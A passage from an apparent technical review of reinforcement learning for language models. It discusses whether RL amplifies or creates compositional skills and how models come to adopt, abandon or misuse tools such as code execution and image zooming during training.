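Qu distinguishes three cases that make these disagreements easier to understand. In amplification, the starting model has the component skills and already produces some complete solutions. In composition-limited training, it has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution. In acquisition-limited training, it lacks some of the skills.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. The problems required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Three small models received different supervised training and then 150 GRPO updates. The table gives the share of 150 test problems each model solved within 64 attempts per problem, before and after reinforcement learning.

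| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |

Among the models that had learned F and G only separately, only Gemma improved with reinforcement learning. Qu found that Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. That may be as little as one success in about 20,000 attempts, which was enough for training to build on but too rare for the test to detect. Gemma had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, so its ability had looked completely new.

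This result should make us cautious about any claim based on zero successes in a test. It may also help explain why composition experiments disagree. Yuan and colleagues' model already composed functions occasionally before reinforcement learning improved it. Without examples of composition, the models in *Select and Improve* may have produced too few complete solutions to learn from.

The component skills were harder to measure than the framework suggests. The models in the last row had seen G only in combinations and got almost every isolated G problem wrong, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu therefore doesn't claim that testing component skills improves on predictions based on how often a model produces complete solutions. The result also conflicts with a strict reading of Cheng and colleagues' claim that a model must first master each skill separately.

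### Reweighting and discovery

Li and Liu approach the question mathematically. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R(x,y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

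where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The equation has the same form as one in physics for minimising free energy. It multiplies the starting probability of every answer by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

Rare answers can suddenly become common. With a reward of 1 for success and $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 96%, but a rate of 1 in a million would rise to only 2%. Halving $\beta$ would raise the 1-in-a-million rate to 99.8% instead.

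Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that makes behaviour the model can already produce more reliable, including rare behaviour that appears only with many samples. They reserve "creation" for training that changes what a model can practically reach. A solution may require several unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling seldom completes. Training can still reach such a solution if it includes a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or tools that bring in new information. Supervised training can also teach a model something new if its examples come from a better source.

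The equation describes the best policy under the objective, but training finds that policy only if it samples the rewarded answers. Some runs also drop the penalty. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero, so the equation places no limit on how far the policy may move. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a model could develop new shortcuts when rewarded only for the final answer, without an added search procedure or outside information. Solving easier problems was apparently enough to let the model solve harder ones.

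### A comparison that could settle the question

Part of this dispute is about words. If training turns a one-in-a-million solution into a common one, it has reweighted the starting model's behaviour and also expanded what anyone can get from the model in practice. Zhai and colleagues describe their result both ways. People can likewise agree on exactly what Abdulsalam and colleagues' model did and still disagree about whether a shortcut made of familiar steps is a new solution, so more data won't resolve that disagreement.

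There is also a factual disagreement about whether the starting model's attempts already contained the solutions that training makes common. On the amplification view they did, and training found and reinforced them. The alternative view is that some solutions can be found only after earlier updates have changed the policy. The two views predict different outcomes if the policy stops changing while the search continues.

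To test this, researchers could give an unchanged copy of the starting model as many attempts as the reinforcement learning run makes, on the same training problems and with the same sampling settings. They would then train another copy on those attempts, both successes and failures, without collecting new ones. If that copy solved the same test problems as the reinforcement learning run, the solutions had been within the starting model's reach. If it failed on problems that reinforcement learning solved in several repeated runs, the changing policy must have made the difference. The imitation runs by Yuan and by Abdulsalam do not test this, because they kept collecting attempts from the improving model.

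The test should use a model with known pretraining data and a task where a program can check every step, as in the string-rewriting experiment. The token limit should be generous, to distinguish new solutions from shorter ones. For Manufactoria, the test would require about 346,000 attempts by the unchanged model, which should take no longer than the original run.

For tasks with short answers, researchers could also estimate the starting model's success rate without waiting for a success. They would sample answers $y$ from the trained model $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and compute

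$$p_0(\text{success}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{RL}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\,\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting and trained models give to the whole answer $y$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a few thousand samples, this estimate could distinguish a starting success rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. It becomes unreliable for long answers, and it will usually be too low if the starting model has ways of succeeding that the trained model has abandoned.

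## When language models learn to use tools and when they stop

A tool can be useful long before an agent learns to use it, as ramps were for the seekers in hide-and-seek. Language models sometimes use a tool at first and then stop. To explain both, we need to know how training rewards a tool call.

### How a tool call works in training

A language model calls a tool by writing text in a set format. In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models to solve competition mathematics problems using Python. When the model finishes a block of code, the training system pauses generation, runs the code and inserts the output into the text. The model then continues, either giving an answer or writing more code. If the code crashes, the system inserts the last line of the error message so the model can try to fix the code. A search tool works the same way, except that the model writes a query and the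 system inserts the retrieved text.

In the default setup, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no reward for the code itself. The training update excluded the inserted code output, which the model had not written, because training on it might have taught the model to memorise particular results.

The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 for code that failed to run, but this didn't improve performance. They suspect that the penalty encouraged overly simple code, which avoids errors but solves fewer problems.

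Tool calls also slow training. An update took 118 seconds on average without tools, 237 with one call allowed per answer, and 288 with two. Allowing a second call raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but the default limit was one.

### Models that came to rely on code

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 updates, and a growing proportion of the code ran without errors. The models had not been fine-tuned on examples of tool use, but they were Qwen2.5-Math models, pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and the prompt asked them to combine reasoning with programs. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened a behavior that was already common.

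*Agent RL Scaling Law* is better evidence that code use can emerge, because its main model was the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters. An instruction-tuned version of that model never used code when offered the tool, whereas the instruction-tuned mathematics model used code in 95% of its answers. The paper's method is called ZeroTIR, for tool-integrated reasoning learned without demonstrations.

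The share of answers that used code fell at first, then rose substantially to a final 89%. Since it could fall, the base model must already have written some code at the start. The share of correct answers that used code rose sharply along with the reward.

In over 90% of the correct answers that used code, the model ran only one program, even when it was allowed more. The paper suggests that early attempts with several calls received little reward because the code was poor, so the model learned to make only one. Extra calls could still be useful. When both were allowed 16 calls at test time, a model trained with up to eight calls scored over ten percentage points higher on AIME problems than one trained with up to two.

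Two learning algorithms reached similar accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter model, but one needed about 400 updates and the other more than 700. A 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to 2 calls hardly used code and scored about the same as one trained without tools (10.3% against 10.6%). Runs with limits of 4 and 20 calls used code often and scored 16.3% and 17.2%. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance rather than the limit.

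In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate written solutions in which they had replaced calculations with code and its output. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning with code execution then raised it to 67.0% in 400 updates, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on text alone reached 40.0% after 1,080.

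Reinforcement learning also changed how the model used code:

- The share of answers containing code rose to nearly 98%.
- The first code appeared earlier in the answer, and programs became almost five times as long.
- Answers became about 40% shorter, because code replaced long written calculations.

In one answer, the model's code crashed because a function was undefined, and the model then identified the mistake and wrote a working version. Feng and colleagues call this an emergent "aha moment" because their examples did not explicitly teach the model to correct code. But the skill may not have been new to the model, since pretraining text contains many discussions of programming errors.

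*ReTool*, from ByteDance, is one of the more detailed company accounts of learned tool use. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) describe other industry reports on training agents to search code as anecdotal and lacking a clear training recipe, so they make it hard to tell what reinforcement learning added.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports similar growth on a smaller scale. In the number game Countdown, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on tool use raised the number of working tool calls per rollout from below one to about one, and accuracy also improved.

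### Settling on a few commands

Sutawika and colleagues gave their agents a Unix terminal and asked them to find which parts of a software project to change to fix a reported problem. The reward measured how well the files, modules and functions the agents named matched those changed in the real fix. The agents could hardly avoid using the terminal, so the experiment shows which commands they came to prefer.

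The 14-billion-parameter agent initially used many commands. After about 200 updates, it relied mostly on two: ripgrep, which searches files for text, and sed, which can print selected lines. The 4-billion-parameter agent also came to use only a handful. During training, the larger agent's score for finding the right files rose from 43 to 69 out of 100.

The agent may have narrowed its range of commands because it had found an efficient method, especially as it had only four turns per task. Early success may also have led it to stop trying alternatives. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to train another agent that kept using a wider range of commands and compare the two agents' scores.

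A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero before training, so it learned to imitate 4,000 successful searches by the 14-billion-parameter agent before reinforcement learning began. Imitation raised its score for finding files to 47, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55. The demonstrations supplied the first successes, as the warm-up did in Manufactoria.

### A rule for growth and decline

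As with aircraft in AlphaStar, a tool's eventual usefulness can't affect training until the model has learned to use it well. Let $u$ be the share of rollouts that call the tool, $a$ their current success rate, and $b$ the success rate of rollouts without it. If we treat calling the tool and answering directly as the two actions in the earlier policy-gradient formula, then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2(a-b)\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

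Tool use grows only while $a$ is greater than $b$. If early calls succeed 20% of the time and direct answers succeed 35% of the time, tool use falls even if practised calls would succeed 60% of the time, because the update depends on the success rate of the early calls.

The comparison has to be between attempts at the same problem, as in GRPO, because a model may use code mostly on hard problems. Its answers with code could then be less accurate overall than its answers without code, even if code helps on every problem.

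*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that tool use can hurt a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. Prompting a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools lowered its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.0% to 5.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 31.6% to 20.2%.

The paper then trained the smaller model with several methods, including that of *ReTool* and a new one, TACA, designed to preserve tool use. The published totals for the first 100 updates let us calculate the success rates with and without the tool.

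| Training method | Rollouts with a tool call | Success with the tool | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReTool* method | 1.5% | 28% | 49% |
| TACA | 76% | 55% | 25% |

Both rows fit the rule. Under the *ReTool* method, answers that used the tool did worse than those that didn't, and the model increasingly stopped using it, even though the prompt included an instruction to run code at least once. Under TACA, answers that used the tool did better, and tool use remained common. The totals cover different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, and TACA directly encouraged tool calls.

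Overall training accuracy was almost the same in both runs, at 49.2% and 48.1%, so giving up the tool did not visibly reduce accuracy at that stage. But on the six benchmarks, the final model trained with TACA averaged 33.2%, against 28.6% for the other. This is close to the hypothetical case, in which a model gives up a tool before it has practiced enough to benefit from it.

### Why use may dip and then recover

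If calls improve with practice, tool use can start to fall and then recover. Let $m$ be the amount of practice, meaning training time multiplied by the share of rollouts that use the tool, and suppose that

$$a = 0.6 - 0.4\,e^{-m/M}$$

The success rate with the tool then starts at 20% and approaches 60%, more slowly when $M$ is larger. If direct answers keep succeeding 35% of the time, tool use matches that rate after about $0.47M$ units of practice. The table shows what happens if the model initially uses the tool in 20% of rollouts.

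| Slowness of learning, $M$ | Lowest share of rollouts with the tool | Time until the share returns to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | about 70 |
| 30 | 4% | about 470 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 74,000 |

A tool that is quick to learn produces a shallow dip in tool use, much like the one in *Agent RL Scaling Law*. If the tool takes ten times as much practice to learn, recovery takes about a thousand times as long, because the model gets less practice as it uses the tool less. A real training run would usually end before the recovery, and the model would seem to have abandoned the tool.

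This calculation uses exact gradients and assumes that direct answers don't improve. In practice, direct answers usually improve, which raises the level that tool calls must reach. Demonstrations help by making early tool calls more successful and more common.

### Tool-use collapse in a visual agent

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) studied a case in which tool use almost disappeared while accuracy improved. Their agent, Mini-o3, answers questions about images and can zoom in on part of a picture. Earlier supervised and reinforcement learning had taught it to use the zoom tool. They then trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which way a person in a photograph is facing.

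At first, the agent used the tool in about 20% of rollouts, but by update 80 this had fallen to about 2%. The researchers call this decline tool-use collapse. Meanwhile, the agent's accuracy on a separate set of 5,250 questions rose from 54.5% before this training to 59.2% by update 80. They repeated the training with tools banned, with a bonus for correct answers that used the tool, and with an adjustment that kept entropy from falling too far.

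| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tools banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy adjustment | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy adjustment, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which builders need during construction and then remove. In their view, zooming in early exposes the model to more of the image and helps it learn to answer without zooming later. They point out that the model with access to the tool ended up performing better than the one without it, even though it had almost stopped zooming.

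That difference is only 1.1 percentage points, about 58 of the 5,250 questions, and two runs that differ only in their seed could easily be that far apart. The model with tools banned also started from Mini-o3, so it had used the tool extensively before this stage of training. The comparison therefore tests the value of a little extra tool use, not of tool experience as a whole.

The results with the entropy adjustment are better evidence for scaffolding. Accuracy was 5.1 points higher with tools than without, and the model zoomed in on more varied places than under ordinary training. A test on medical images with other tools also showed tool use declining under ordinary training, and the entropy adjustment again gave the best accuracy. But these results still don't include repeated runs, and the adjustment may interact with a ban on tools in other ways.

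The bonus shows how a reward can keep a tool in use without making it very useful. If a correct answer with the tool earns $1 + \lambda$ instead of 1, tool use grows when

$$(1+\lambda)a > b$$

In the example with success rates of 20% and 35%, any bonus above 0.75 would make the less successful strategy more common. In the visual agent, the bonus raised tool use to 100% but improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. Even with that much practice, zooming did not become much better than answering directly, so the decline in zooming under ordinary training probably reduced accuracy very little.

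The cause of the decline is less clear. Training can penalize longer rollouts if it treats running out of turns as a failure, but Kim and colleagues excluded those that ran out of turns from the comparison. They also used a version of the update intended to reduce the preference for short answers, and tool use still fell. Testing the rule here would require success rates with and without the tool on the same questions.

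*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gives a possible reason why practice with a similar tool had limited value. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the errors the tool caused on questions the model could already answer. It did less to help the model use the tool to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. In one model, the researchers examined 370 failures that persisted throughout training even when the tool was available. The model had not called the tool in 271 of them.

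### When calls continue but stop working

A model can also keep calling a tool while getting worse at using it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Accuracy peaked at 39.0% after 200 updates and fell to 26.6% after 500, below the 35% of a comparison model without tools. The share of rollouts with a tool call averaged 68% up to update 200 and 72% afterwards, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%.

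The paper traces the decline partly to retries. In tests, the final model called the tool again in the next turn 89% of the time when its first call failed, but only 12% of the time when that call succeeded. Wrong answers therefore tended to contain more calls, and every call in a wrong answer received the same negative advantage, even if it had worked.

For one problem, the total credit assigned to the tokens in tool calls is

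$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\right)$$

$M$ is now the number of turns the model wrote across the group, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, counting each rollout once per turn. $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is negative if incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

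This can happen even when the tool helps. Suppose four of eight rollouts use the tool. Three of them make one call each and succeed, while the fourth makes five calls and fails. Only one of the four rollouts without the tool succeeds, so the success rate is 75% with the tool and 25% without it. But if all calls are equally long, the total credit for calls is negative, because correct rollouts contain 3 calls in 7 turns and incorrect ones contain 5 calls in 9 turns.

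In this example, the decision to make a first call still gets positive credit because three of the four first calls led to correct answers, while the later calls get negative credit. This could explain why the model kept using the tool while its calls became less reliable. The growth-or-decline rule therefore applies to the decision to use a tool, not to everything the model does with it.

Long answers made the problem worse because the update averaged over tokens, which gave longer rollouts more weight. Total tool credit was negative in 81% of the 500 batches. If each rollout had counted equally, it would have been negative in 8%.

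TACA changes how it assigns credit in three ways. It raises the advantage of tool-call tokens when their average is negative, compares the rewards of answers with and without the tool on the same problem, and keeps training the model on calls from earlier correct answers. Removing any one of these lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark accuracy by about three points. The second change is close to the growth-or-decline rule, but makes the comparison an explicit part of the update. The paper leaves variation between seeds to further work, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

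In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more abrupt failure. Their models had to complete tasks with several tools and were rewarded only if the whole interaction was correct. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, its performance often dropped to near zero.

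The tool calls had become malformed. Each call needs special markers to show where the call begins and where the model's turn ends. During training, the model began producing these markers too often, including in ordinary text. Eventually it often opened a call and ended its turn immediately, without naming a tool. Training can't easily restore the correct form when so few successes remain.

Hao and colleagues argue that the trained model still had the underlying ability and that its score on the original call format understated it, because the model was relatively stable when they tested it with a different format. Training on correct examples first kept the Qwen2.5 model stable, but a newer 1.7-billion-parameter model still sometimes collapsed. Alternating imitation with reinforcement learning also made training more stable, but performance suffered on formats and tasks unlike the training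 examples.

### How the five explanations fare

Competition plays no part in these cases, since no opponent was setting the models new problems.

What a model learned in earlier training explains much about whether it takes up a tool. Li and colleagues' models already wrote code in 40% of their answers, and demonstrations gave other models a better start. But earlier training doesn't determine how tool use changes afterward. Mini-o3 had learned to zoom in before its final training and then almost stopped doing so, and the base model in *Agent RL Scaling Law* learned to use code without demonstrations.

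The timing also depends partly on what the model has already tried and how gradient updates change its behaviour. A model has to practise tool calls to get better at them, but training makes the calls less frequent as long as they do worse than direct answers. Small differences in how often the model calls tools at the start, or how often those early calls succeed, could therefore decide whether tool use recovers or disappears. This may be why similar small models in *Agent RL Scaling Law* ended up with such different amounts of code use, though single runs can't confirm it.

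These were real changes in the models' behaviour, not artifacts of measurement, but a single measure can hide them. Accuracy rose while the visual agent stopped using its tool, and the rate of tool use stayed steady while successful calls fell.

Researchers could test the role of practice by copying a model just as its tool use begins to fall. They would train one copy normally and require the other to use the tool in half of its rollouts. They would remove the requirement once those rollouts succeeded more often than the rest or stopped improving. If tool use then grew in the second copy but disappeared in the first, lack of practice would have caused the decline. If rollouts with the tool never succeeded more often than those without it, even with practice, abandoning the tool would have been correct.
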